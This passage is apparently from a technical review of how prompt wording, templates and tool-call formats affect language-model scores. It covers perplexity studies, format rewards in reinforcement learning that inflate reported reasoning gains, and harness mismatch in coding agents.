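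They wrote a few prompts for each task, then paraphrased them with GPT-3 and machine translation to get about 100 to 180 prompts per task. The prompts therefore differed mostly in wording, with some differences in punctuation. With the largest OPT model, accuracy was 40.9% for "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% for "What is the most accurate label for this news article?"

The next table covers the classification tasks for two models from 2022. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy always rose as perplexity fell, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. The last two columns compare, in percentage points, the average accuracy of the three lowest-perplexity prompts with that of the handwritten prompts.

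| Task | Rank correlation, OPT-175B | Rank correlation, Bloom-176B | Gain, OPT | Gain, Bloom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.81 | −0.44 | +6.5 | −12.5 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.18 | −0.51 | +10.2 | +10.0 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | −0.42 | −0.21 | −5.7 | +1.0 |
| Emotions | −0.32 | −0.55 | −1.1 | +3.6 |
| Grammar (CoLA) | −0.02 | −0.26 | +3.1 | +3.6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | +0.20 | −0.14 | +1.4 | +2.5 |
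| Offensive tweets | +0.23 | −0.03 | −2.3 | +7.8 |

Most of the correlations had the predicted sign, but they ranged from very strong to negligible, and two for OPT had the opposite sign. The results were more consistent when the models translated single words. For OPT, the correlation between perplexity and the log-probability of the right answer was between −0.44 and −0.48 in all nine languages, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between prompts.

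Part of the translation result came from formatting, because prompts that put the words in quotation marks had both lower perplexity and better results. Among prompts that all used quotation marks, the correlation between perplexity and performance weakened to a range of −0.28 to −0.38. Gonen and colleagues found almost no significant correlation between prompt length and performance, so length doesn't explain the pattern.

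Choosing the prompts with the lowest perplexity raised accuracy by an average of only 1.8 points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom. On AG News, where the correlation looked promising, Bloom's three chosen prompts scored 51.0%, about the same as the average of all the prompts and well below the 63.5% average of the handwritten ones. Still, the method needs no answer key, and the chosen prompts gave more stable results than the handwritten ones.

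The study supports the idea that familiarity helps, but doesn't establish that it causes the better results. An awkward paraphrase is likely to be both less probable and less clear, and the lack of clarity might cause the worse results. The mixture account also gives a reason to expect an imperfect correlation, because perplexity measures how expected a prompt is, not whether good answers usually follow it.

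### What a change of format does inside a model

The format can act as evidence only if the model retains information about it until it writes the answer. Sclar and colleagues tested this in LLaMA-2-7B using the model's last hidden state, the list of 4,096 numbers from which it computes the probabilities of the first answer token. For each of 31 tasks, they recorded this list for 1,000 questions in ten formats, reduced it to its 100 most informative dimensions, and trained a separate program to identify the format from them. The program was right at least 98% of the time on every task.

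The last words of a prompt also differ between formats, so it isn't surprising that the hidden states do. More usefully, when the program had only the two most informative dimensions, its accuracy varied more between tasks and tended to be higher on tasks with larger spreads. The correlation was 0.42 overall and 0.56 with five solved examples. Formats that the model represents very differently therefore tend to give more varied scores. This analysis doesn't measure whether the better formats were more common in training.

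Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give a mathematical description of how such differences affect the output. Let **h** be the hidden state at some layer and $y$ the right answer token. If two prompts with the same meaning produce states $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$, and $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ is the difference between them, the change in the answer's log-probability is approximately

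$$\Delta \log p(y) \approx \nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log p(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0) \cdot \Delta\mathbf{h}$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}$ gives the direction in which the log-probability rises fastest, and its length gives the steepness. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the function as a straight slope near $\mathbf{h}_0$. It follows that

$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \lesssim \|\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log p(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)\| \times \|\Delta\mathbf{h}\|$$

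The change in log-probability is at most about the steepness multiplied by the distance between the two states. If the distance is tiny, the two prompts must give nearly the same probability. If it is large, they may give very different ones, but they don't have to, because the states may differ in a direction that doesn't affect the probability.

Liu and Chu measured both quantities in open models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The slope became less steep, but the product of the two still rose. An image classifier they trained for comparison moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models are sensitive to prompts because the models move equivalent prompts further apart instead of grouping them.

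The comparison is weaker than it looks. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu first scaled every vector to a length of 1, which limits the distance between any two vectors to 2. They can't have done this for the language model, because it had a distance of 70. Some of the growth may therefore come from vectors being longer in later layers. A straight-line approximation may also be inaccurate over such a large distance.

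Other results in the same study support the link to sensitivity. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. When Liu and Chu forced the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell. In Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces, punctuation and capitals, and then paraphrases. Liu and Chu suggest that a typing error breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact.

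They also compared how much the template and the question each affected the model's raw output scores. Across 12 templates and 500 questions per dataset, the template accounted for more of the variation in nearly every model. This variation does not necessarily change the model's answers, because a template can raise or lower the scores of all the answer options together.

A change of format can also alter how the model uses the question without changing its answer. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured the joint effects of groups of words. For two words *a* and *b*, the joint effect is

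$$I_{ab} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$$

where *v* is the log-odds of the right answer when only those words of the question and options are visible, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the value when none are. The result is the part of the effect that appears only when both words are present. Larger groups have a similar formula.

One question asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing the label "Answers" to "ANSWERS" switched the model's choice from dogs to chickens. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The capital letters had apparently disrupted the combination of words that the model needed to reach the right answer.

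Even when the model's answer stayed the same, most of the important joint effects reversed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half. These measurements depend on hiding words from the model, which itself creates unusual inputs, so they may exaggerate the instability in ordinary use. Qin and colleagues found that, across 50 open models, the joint effects were more stable in instruction-tuned models than in base models, and more stable with solved examples than without. Both findings fit the mixture account, since instruction tuning and examples make it clearer what kind of text is involved. Larger models were also more stable, which the account doesn't directly predict.

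The analyses by Liu and Chu and by Qin and colleagues help explain how a small change can have a large effect. They don't use information about the training data, so they can't show why one format works better than another.

### Training on more templates

A stronger test is to change the training and see whether sensitivity also changes. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reports the closest experiment to this, in which the researcher trained copies of the same base models on the same questions with different numbers of templates. The templates came from a public collection of human-written prompts and varied in both wording and layout.

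The training data covered 48 datasets for tasks including question answering, summarization and sentiment classification. The test used 11 datasets for other tasks, such as common-sense reasoning and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models had therefore seen neither the test tasks nor their templates in this training. The researcher varied the number of templates only for the two smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, and trained all their parameters.

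The score was Rouge-L, which measures how much of the reference answer appears in the same order in the model's reply. The researcher also measured how much the score for each question varied between templates. If question *j* scores $s_{jl}$ with template *l*, and $\bar{s}_j$ is its average over *k* templates, the variance is

$$v_j = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}(s_{jl} - \bar{s}_j)^2$$

This average leaves out questions that the model failed with every template, because consistently wrong answers would otherwise count as stable. The table shows the results on the unseen tasks, with Rouge-L on a scale of 0 to 100. "Worst" is the average score with the worst template for each dataset.

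| Training templates per dataset | Llama: mean | Llama: worst | Llama: variance | Qwen: mean | Qwen: worst | Qwen: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 27.4 | 0.149 | 52.1 | 37.9 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 52.7 | 32.6 | 0.127 | 53.2 | 37.9 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 26.9 | 0.120 | 53.8 | 39.2 | 0.125 |
| 5.3 on average | 52.2 | 30.9 | 0.114 | 54.8 | 44.1 | 0.124 |
| 6.3 on average | 54.1 | 37.5 | 0.114 | 54.9 | 45.2 | 0.119 |

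Going from one template to the full set raised the worst-template score by about 10 points for Llama and 7 for Qwen. The mean rose by 6 points for Llama and 3 for Qwen, and variance fell by about a quarter for Llama and a tenth for Qwen.

The gains were larger when the researcher tested new questions from the training datasets with the templates used in training. Training with an average of 5.3 templates instead of one raised Llama's mean score on these familiar tasks by 12 points and its worst-template score by 19, compared with 4 points each on the unseen tasks. Llama's variance fell by 58% on the familiar tasks and 23% on the unseen ones, while Qwen's fell by 52% and 7%. As the explanation predicts, practice with a format helps most with that format, and only some of the benefit carries over to new tasks and templates.

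The pattern has exceptions. Llama did worse with three templates than with two. The researcher suggests the third template was poor, since training on it alone also gave a low mean. Yet that single-template run had a variance of 0.103, lower than that of any Llama run in the table. So a model can give fairly steady answers after seeing only one template per dataset, even if its answers are worse on average.

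Training on one well-chosen template per dataset did not work as well as training on several. The researcher used results from an earlier run to pick the best and worst template for each dataset, then trained models on each selection. Qwen's mean score was higher with the supposedly worst templates (54.1) than with the best ones (53.2). For both models, every single-template run had a lower mean than the run with 5.3 templates.

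However, the researcher showed each question once in every template, so a model with six templates trained for about six times as many steps as a model with one. Early trials found no benefit from longer training, but the final comparison doesn't rule out some effect of the extra steps.

Results for two 8-billion-parameter models were mixed. The researcher trained only a small set of added parameters, and compared training on the first template with training on several. With several templates, Llama-3.1-8B's worst-template score rose from 49.5 to 52.3 and its variance fell slightly. Qwen3-8B's mean score rose by about a point, but its worst-template score fell from 44.2 to 43.4 and its variance did not improve. The researcher suspects that the unusual result came from leaving Qwen3-8B's output layer untrained. There is therefore fairly good evidence that training on more templates makes two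 small models more robust, but the evidence for larger models is uncertain.

### What familiarity leaves unexplained

Some large differences occur between formats that would both seem familiar. Sclar and colleagues describe a task in which a model had to sort passages into four types of stereotype. It scored 4.3% with this format:

```
passage:<text>
 answer:<text>
```

It scored 82.6% with this one:

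```
passage <text>
 answer <text>
```

A label with a colon is probably much more common than one without, yet it gave a score far below chance. Writing the labels entirely in capitals had no consistent effect either, lowering accuracy by 10 points on one task and raising it by 7 on another. The mixture account could fit these results if the colon happened to suggest the wrong kind of text, but it gives no reason to expect that in advance.

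Two models can also have low perplexity on the same prompts and still perform best with different ones. Gonen and colleagues compared OPT and Bloom on each classification task. On average, the models shared 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate prompts.

The best template often depends on the question, too. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, the researcher compared the gap between the best and worst template for a whole dataset with the average gap for individual questions:

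$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{gap for the dataset}}{\text{average gap for a question}}$$

ρ is the share of the variation on individual questions that disappears when templates are compared by their average scores. It would be 0 if the same template were best for every question and another were always worst, but it averaged 54% and exceeded 70% on some tasks. If one template were simply more familiar than another, that wouldn't explain why their order changes from question to question.

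The same thesis shows that format sensitivity can also depend on how training combines the changes from different templates. The researcher calculated separately how each template would change Llama-3.2-1B. For 57% of the parameters, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages these changes, so some of them cancel out. The researcher tried a method that keeps only the larger changes and, for each parameter, averages those that agree with the dominant direction. With the same questions and templates, this cut the variance from 0.119 to 0.067 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.111 to 0.056 for Qwen3-0.6B, while the mean scores stayed almost the same. The method did not give the same advantage on the two larger models.

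For many commercial models, nobody outside the company can measure how familiar a format is. The training data are secret, so outsiders can't count how often a format occurs or check what usually follows it. Calculating perplexity requires the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, which many services don't disclose. Perplexity may also be a poor measure of how often a format appeared in an instruction-tuned model's training data, because developers often train these models to predict only the replies. A format could appear in thousands of user messages without the model learning to predict it.

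This explanation can become circular without an independent measure of what the training data contained. If a format works badly, a tester can always suppose that it was rare in the training data or that bad answers usually followed it. The proposed explanation of the Qwen2.5-Math results has this weakness. Testing it would require seeing the training data or training a comparable model with a different format.

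## Have gains from better formatting been mistaken for gains in reasoning?

Researchers usually judge a training method by comparing a model's scores before and after training. If the test uses a format that the model handles badly at the start, part of the improvement may come from learning the format. This is especially likely with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a common way to train models to reason, because it rewards a reply only when a program can find the right answer in it.

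### How training can reward a format

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own replies. One widely used method, which Liu and colleagues describe, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of *G* replies. A program gives reply *i* a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it finds the right final answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reply's advantage is

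$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

Training then makes the tokens in replies with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in replies with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose a model writes eight replies and four of them reach the right answer, but only two put it in the box that the program checks. Those two replies have an advantage of about 1.73. The other six have an advantage of −0.58, including the two with right answers that the program did not count. Training therefore favours putting the answer in the box as well as getting it right.

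If the grading program could read only 60% of a model's replies at first, learning to put its answers in the box every time could raise the model's score from 42% to 70% with no improvement in its mathematics.

### The disputed starting scores

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay on seven well-known reinforcement learning papers, some of which reported large gains from a single training question, random rewards or no external reward. They compared each paper's score for the model before reinforcement learning with the developer's official figures or with the standardized tests in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Most of the papers had reported much lower starting scores than these sources. In several cases, the score a paper reported after training was still below the other sources' score for the model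 before training.

Chandak and his co-authors concluded that testers could have obtained several of the gains without training, by using a suitable prompt format, better answer parsing, the recommended sampling settings, a longer reply limit or a few solved examples. Some of the official figures came from prompts with solved examples, while some of the papers used none. Chandak and his co-authors concede that this comparison isn't entirely fair, but argue that a method for improving reasoning should at least beat a prompt that requires no training.

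The best-known dispute concerns *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao and colleagues. It reported a starting score of about 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%. The table adds each reported gain to the 49% and compares the total with 64.3%. The last two columns are approximate.

| Reward during training | Reported gain, in points | Implied final score | Points above 64.3% |
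|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 28.8 | 78% | 14 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 26.5 | 76% | 11 |
| Wrong answers | 24.6 | 74% | 9 |
| Right answers, one training question | 24.4 | 73% | 9 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70% | 6 |
| Format only | 16.4 | 65% | 1 |

With the higher starting score, the gain from right answers halves and the gain from a format reward almost disappears. But the table combines scores from two test setups, which was a reader's main objection in the comments on the essay. A better setup might add 15 points to both the score before training and the score after it, leaving the gain unchanged. The reader also thought 49% was plausible, because Qwen's developers had reported only 55.4% with four solved examples.

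Chandak and colleagues replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH benchmark and not the 500-question subset, for which two other papers gave starting scores of 63.6% and 64.8%. They agreed that ideally someone would retest every model in one setup, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. They defended the narrower point that if different test settings can raise the score, it's unclear whether the training improved reasoning. The reader took this to mean that the papers provide too little evidence for their conclusions, not that the conclusions are false, and a comparison of published scores can't establish more than that.

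### Retesting models in one setup

Hochlehnert and colleagues had already run the fairer comparison for three other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used the same software and answer extraction for every model, chose the best sampling settings for each, and averaged ten runs on the small benchmarks and three on the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Before training | SimpleRL-Zoo | LIMR | Oat-Zero |
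|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.3 | 76.9 | 76.5 | 79.4 |
| Minerva | 17.3 | 30.1 | 34.9 | 34.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.0 | 39.3 | 39.3 | 43.8 |
| AMC | 56.2 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 66.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.7 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 7.8 | 8.8 |

Gains of 12 to 15 points on MATH-500 remain, so a better setup doesn't explain all of the improvement attributed to training. But none of the models clearly improved on AIME 2025, the newest of these competitions. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to older benchmarks.

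They also varied the test setup. Of the three prompts they compared, models generally did best with an instruction written for mathematics inside their own chat template, and instruction-tuned models lost accuracy without the template. Short reply limits lowered scores by cutting off solutions. Chance also had a large effect on the 30-question AIME. On the benchmarks they examined, scores from repeated runs of the same model had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Liu and colleagues had reported 43.3% on AIME 2024 for their model Oat-Zero, but it averaged 28.0% over ten runs here. A gain of a few points from one run on such a small test is therefore weak evidence for any training method.

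### Training with a mismatched template

The choice of template can change the apparent gain even when the final score is the same. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the R1 template, with the Qwen template and with the question alone, using four question sets for each. The sets ranged from simple arithmetic to a varied collection of 57,000 questions. With a suitable set, the model averaged about 40% on five benchmarks in all three formats. The starting scores in this table are the averages from their earlier template test.

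| Format | Before training | After training | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | About 40% | 32 points |
| Qwen template | 24.2% | About 40% | 16 points |
| Question alone | 33.1% | About 40% | 7 points |

A researcher who used only the R1 template could report a gain of 32 points from reinforcement learning, but removing the template would have produced 25 of those points without training. Liu and colleagues say the template destroys an ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds.

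The rebuilding still required suitable training data. With the R1 template, training on a narrow set of questions led to a lower final score. With the Qwen template, training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems much easier than the tests, gave the best result and nearly doubled accuracy. Liu and colleagues infer that simple questions are enough to reinforce correct reasoning the model can already produce, but that a model badly mismatched with its template needs training on a broader range of questions.

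They also tested Llama-3.2-3B, a base model that was weaker at mathematics. Reinforcement learning alone improved it only slightly, but helped much more after further pretraining on mathematical text and on questions joined to their answers. This fits their view that pretraining had prepared the Qwen models for the task, but the extra text taught both mathematics and a format, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

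Training can also create a mismatch with the test. Shi, Chen and colleagues (*R3L*, 2026) trained models to put their reasoning and answers inside tags. They warn that on benchmarks unlike the training data, scores after training can fall below those of untrained models given a boxed-answer prompt. A before-and-after comparison can therefore also understate what a model learned.

### Rewarding only the format

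Rewarding only format is a more direct way to measure its effect. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 72.8%, almost as high as with 1,209 training questions. The researchers then repeated both kinds of training, but rewarded any reply that contained an extractable answer, right or wrong.

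The next table gives the results with 1,209 questions. Its last column shows the gain from the format reward as a share of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward | Right-answer reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 36.0% | 65.0% | 73.6% | 77% |
| AMC | 28.1% | 45.9% | 50.6% | 79% |
| OlympiadBench | 22.2% | 29.9% | 33.6% | 68% |
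| Minerva | 8.1% | 17.6% | 32.4% | 39% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.6% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 22% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 8.3% | 17.1% | 15% |
| Average | 17.6% | 28.7% | 35.9% | 61% |

On average, the format reward produced about three fifths of the gain. Its share was smallest on AIME, where learning to state an answer helps little if the model can't solve the problem. AIME has few questions, though, so its scores are imprecise. Results were similar with one training question, averaging 29.2% with the format reward and 35.0% with a reward for right answers.

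Better formatting here includes finishing a reply and stating an answer, as well as putting that answer in a box. Wang and colleagues had a second model check MATH-500 replies for the right answer anywhere in the text, whether or not it was boxed. It accepted 35.8% of replies before training and 74.6% near the end of training, almost the same as the ordinary grading program's figures. The gain therefore did not come only from boxing answers that the model was already writing. Before training, up to about 40% of its replies ended in repetition, compared with about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A model that learns to stop repeating itself and state an answer will give more right answers even if its reasoning is no better.

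Other unusual training signals produced scores close to those of the format reward. When Wang and colleagues labelled the sail problem with a nonsense answer that the model never produced, the model still reached 64.4% on MATH-500. It reached 63.4% with no reward, only a term in the training objective that encourages varied output. They suspect that this training also worked by fixing the format, but they did not test the mechanism.

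They then put the sail problem and a solution written by the model into the prompt, with no training. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over six benchmarks from 22.4% to 37.4%, compared with 40.2% after training on the same problem. The prompt thus achieved 84% of the gain from training, but only 45% for the 1.5B model. Four official examples from Qwen's developers slightly lowered the 7B model's average, so testing only those would have missed most of the available improvement.

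### Gains outside the training subject

Researchers often take a higher MMLU score after mathematical training as evidence that better reasoning carries over to other subjects. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, tested how much of this apparent transfer comes from answer extraction. Lyu collected replies from base models and from the versions trained with reinforcement learning, then graded the same replies with different programs. If $g_{\text{rep}}$ is the gain that a public grading program reports and $g_{\text{fix}}$ is the gain found by a program that accepts an answer in a box or clearly stated in the text, then

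$$\text{format share} = \frac{g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

In one example, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its reply by naming option B in a sentence, and the trained version put B in a box. Both were right, but a program that read only boxes gave credit to the second alone. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the choice of program changed the gain from these two models' replies as follows:

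| Where the program looks for the answer | Gain after training, in points |
|---|---|
| Last box only | 30.6 |
| Box or clearly stated answer (Lyu's program) | 9.8 |
| Box first, then letters in the text | 1.0 |
| A line that begins "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Lyu combined results from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge for four pairs of 7B models. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public scoring programs but only 4.0 with Lyu's program, so 82% of the gain was attributed to format. That share was 77% when language models read a sample of the replies instead, and 79% even when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

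The 82% figure doesn't apply to published results in general. Lyu wrote the prompts, chose box-reading programs for these benchmarks, and included only comparisons in which the public program showed a clear gain. Including every comparison with a nonzero gain lowered the share to 75%. The share was 56% for the public program that also looks for letters in the text. With a different system message, the share for one pair of models on MMLU was only 31%, because the base model often gave no readable answer.

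For a 32B model trained with another method, the share was 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of −19% to 20%. That base model already boxed nearly all its answers when asked, so it had little to gain from learning to box them. The difference might be due to model size, the training method or the particular base model.

### When wrong rewards work

Even a poor training signal might bring out an ability that a model already has but fails to show in a test. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Mirage or Method?* by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with right, random, wrong and format-only rewards. They predicted that poor rewards would help only on tasks where a model often found a right answer within several attempts. The table gives accuracy in percent on MATH-500, the Operation section of the reasoning test KOR-Bench, and the logic puzzles in SynLogic.

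| Reward | Qwen: MATH-500 | Qwen: Operation | Qwen: SynLogic | Llama: MATH-500 | Llama: Operation | Llama: SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
| Right answers | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 76.0 | 21.0 |
| Random | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Wrong answers | 57.0 | 60.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 70.0 | 0.8 |
| Format only | 55.3 | 37.2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 68.8 | 0.8 |

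The SynLogic results are the clearest evidence here that reinforcement learning can do more than teach a format. Rewarding right answers raised Qwen's score by 41 points and Llama's by 20, while rewarding the right format had no effect on either model. Training on one example also didn't help on these puzzles, although it raised Qwen's score to 65.2% on MATH-500.

Memorised test questions don't explain all the gains from poor rewards. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen could complete 21% of MATH-500 questions exactly, but none from Operation. Random and wrong rewards still raised its Operation score substantially.

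The starting score may again be too low, however. *Mirage or Method?* reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.8% on MATH-500 before training, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same base model. Training with any of the three poor rewards left the model below 60%, so a better test setup might have raised the score more than that training did. Rewarding right answers raised it to 71.0%, which is higher than either starting score.

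### How much of the gain remains?

Another way to test whether training added a new ability is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. If one is correct, training may have made the model more reliable without enabling it to solve new problems. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models overtook their trained versions when both had enough attempts. But *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that a trained 32B model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME at every number of attempts tested, and that results with many attempts depend on the sampling settings.

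The prompt format also affects this comparison, since a bad format can waste most of the attempts. Chilaka and colleagues examine this dependence in *Pass@k Is Not a Property of a Model* (2026). According to Lyu, they controlled the format given to each model and found that part of the gain from training remained.

For the small Qwen models, the mathematical gains that remain after accounting for format are moderate. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the average gain is about 7 points when the starting score comes from the best format. In Wang and colleagues' work, training with a reward for right answers also scored about 7 points higher than training with a reward for format. The retested 7B models gained 12 to 15 points on MATH-500. If their starting score were the 69.0% that Liu and colleagues obtained with the question alone, the gain would be roughly 8 to 10 points, though the 69.0% comes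 from a different setup.

Better formatting therefore probably accounts for well over half of the largest reported gains in these small mathematical models, and for most of the apparent transfer to other subjects in Lyu's 7B models. It accounts for little or none of the gain in Lyu's 32B pair or on the SynLogic puzzles. The share depends mainly on how badly the starting model handled the test format, so these figures aren't grounds for discounting another model's gains unless its starting score has been measured properly.

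## Do agents depend on the tools and message formats they were trained with?

Most of the tests described so far ended when the model wrote an answer. An agent takes many actions before it finishes, such as searching files, editing code and running tests. It takes each action by writing a tool call that its harness must parse, so an unfamiliar format can stop the agent from acting even when it has worked out what to do.

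### How a tool call works

A tool call is text that software treats as a command, as the programmer Armin Ronacher explains in *Better Models* (2026). A typical call goes through six steps:

1. The harness sends a list of tools along with the conversation. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool takes and their types.
2. Software converts the list and the conversation into one sequence of tokens.
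3. The model generates markers that signal a call, followed by the tool's name and arguments.
4. Software finds the markers and reads the arguments, which are often in JSON.
5. The harness checks the arguments against the schema and, if they are valid, runs the tool.
6. The harness adds the result or an error message to the conversation and runs the model again.

The tool descriptions and results are part of the model's input, and the model has to write its calls in a matching format. Names and schemas vary a lot between harnesses, even for a task as common as editing a file:

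| Where the tool comes from | Tool name | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Pi, a coding harness | `edit` | `path`, and a list called `edits` whose items contain `oldText` and `newText` |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness | `Edit` | `file_path`, `old_string`, `new_string` and an optional `replace_all` |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss models | `apply_patch` | `patch`, a single text that describes the whole change |

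All three tools can make the same change to a file, but their calls contain different tokens. Without further controls, a model follows the schema only because it was trained to. Some services offer a strict mode, which blocks any token that the schema doesn't allow.

### Recovering the tools that gpt-oss expects

OpenAI published scores for gpt-oss-20b with tools, but not the tools or the harness. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reconstructed both. The work started from a large gap between reported scores for the larger gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub in which the repaired program must pass tests. OpenAI reported 62.4%, while a public leaderboard that uses an open-source harness listed 26%.

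In the leaderboard's logs, Mavrin found 860 calls to `apply_patch`, a tool that the harness had not defined. `apply_patch` is the editing tool in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, and Mavrin concludes that the model learned to use it in training. When he added the Codex version of the tool, the problem disappeared.

Mavrin then searched for other tools that the model had learned, using the fact that gpt-oss sometimes calls tools even when the prompt defines none. The procedure had seven steps:

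1. Mavrin extracted 5,683 records from agent logs, each containing the model's intention, its reasoning and the tool it called.
2. Mavrin gave the model 651 of these pieces of reasoning without any tool definitions and recorded which tools it tried to call. The most common was `container.exec`, which runs commands, at 4.8%.
3. More specific prompts, with 240 samples, showed which arguments the model used with each tool.
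4. Mavrin defined the tools found so far and checked whether the model called them more often than before.
5. Mavrin asked the model 160 times to list its file-browsing tools, then compared the lists with the calls it had actually made.
6. Mavrin asked the model to call each tool by name, to collect its usual arguments.
7. Mavrin asked it to describe each tool's arguments, and discarded those that never appeared in a real call.

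The fifth step shows why asking a model which tools it knows isn't enough. The model's lists contained more than 170 different names, most of which it never used.

| Tool | Share of lists that included it | Actual calls | Mavrin's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open_file` | 44.4% | 3 | Real |
| `search` | 34.4% | 11 | Real |
| `print_tree` | 28.1% | 101 | Real |
| `read_file` | 25.0% | 1 | Probably another name for `open_file` |
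| `delete_file` | 8.8% | 0 | Invented |
| `apply_patch` | 2.5% | 8 | Real |

The model rarely listed `apply_patch`, although the larger model had called it hundreds of times. The evidence is strong for `print_tree`, which lists the contents of a directory, but weaker for `open_file`, because the model called it only three times in 1,201 samples.

Defining the recovered tools made the model use them more. On prompts that asked it to explore a project, the share of replies that called `print_tree` rose from 29.4% to 98.6%. Once the main tools were available, the model also stopped calling them by other names.

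Mavrin also found that the model called the tools reliably only when their definitions were in the system message, not in the developer message, where OpenAI's guide puts them. Mavrin gives no figures for this comparison, but it is the most direct evidence in the study that the format itself matters, because only the position of the definitions changed.

### The rebuilt harness

Mavrin's harness wrote and read messages directly in the harmony format. Other services convert these messages to and from a more general format, which may distort them. When the model wrote a malformed call, the harness let it try again up to ten times. The table compares the resulting scores for gpt-oss-20b with OpenAI's.

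| Test | OpenAI's score | Mavrin's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning effort | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2–64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3–57.7% |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium effort | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5–95.0% |

These results are good evidence that an outsider can reproduce OpenAI's scores, and that a low leaderboard score may not reflect the model's ability. But Mavrin changed the tools, the message format and the handling of errors without testing each change separately, so the results don't show how much of the original gap came from unfamiliar tools.

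The leaderboard's 26% is also for gpt-oss-120b, a larger model than the one Mavrin tested. Mavrin assumes the smaller model would have scored no higher in the leaderboard's harness. That is plausible, but the study has no before-and-after comparison for either model. At high reasoning effort, Mavrin also reran attempts that exceeded the model's context limit until the model reached a final message, which gave it extra chances on some problems.

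Tools also add abilities, whether or not the model was trained with them. On AIME 2025, the published score for gpt-oss-20b at medium effort rises from 72.1% without tools to 90.4% with them. A model that can run code can calculate things it would otherwise have to work out in text, so this 18-point gain doesn't measure the effect of familiarity.

### Training in one harness and testing in another

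Researchers can isolate the effect of familiarity more easily when they control the training. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 12,000 successful solutions to software problems. The same stronger model produced both sets of solutions, one in OpenHands, a harness with many features, and the other in mini-swe-agent, which has only a few basic tools. The researchers then tested each copy in both harnesses on SWE-bench Verified.

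| Harness in training | Tested in mini-swe-agent | Tested in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |

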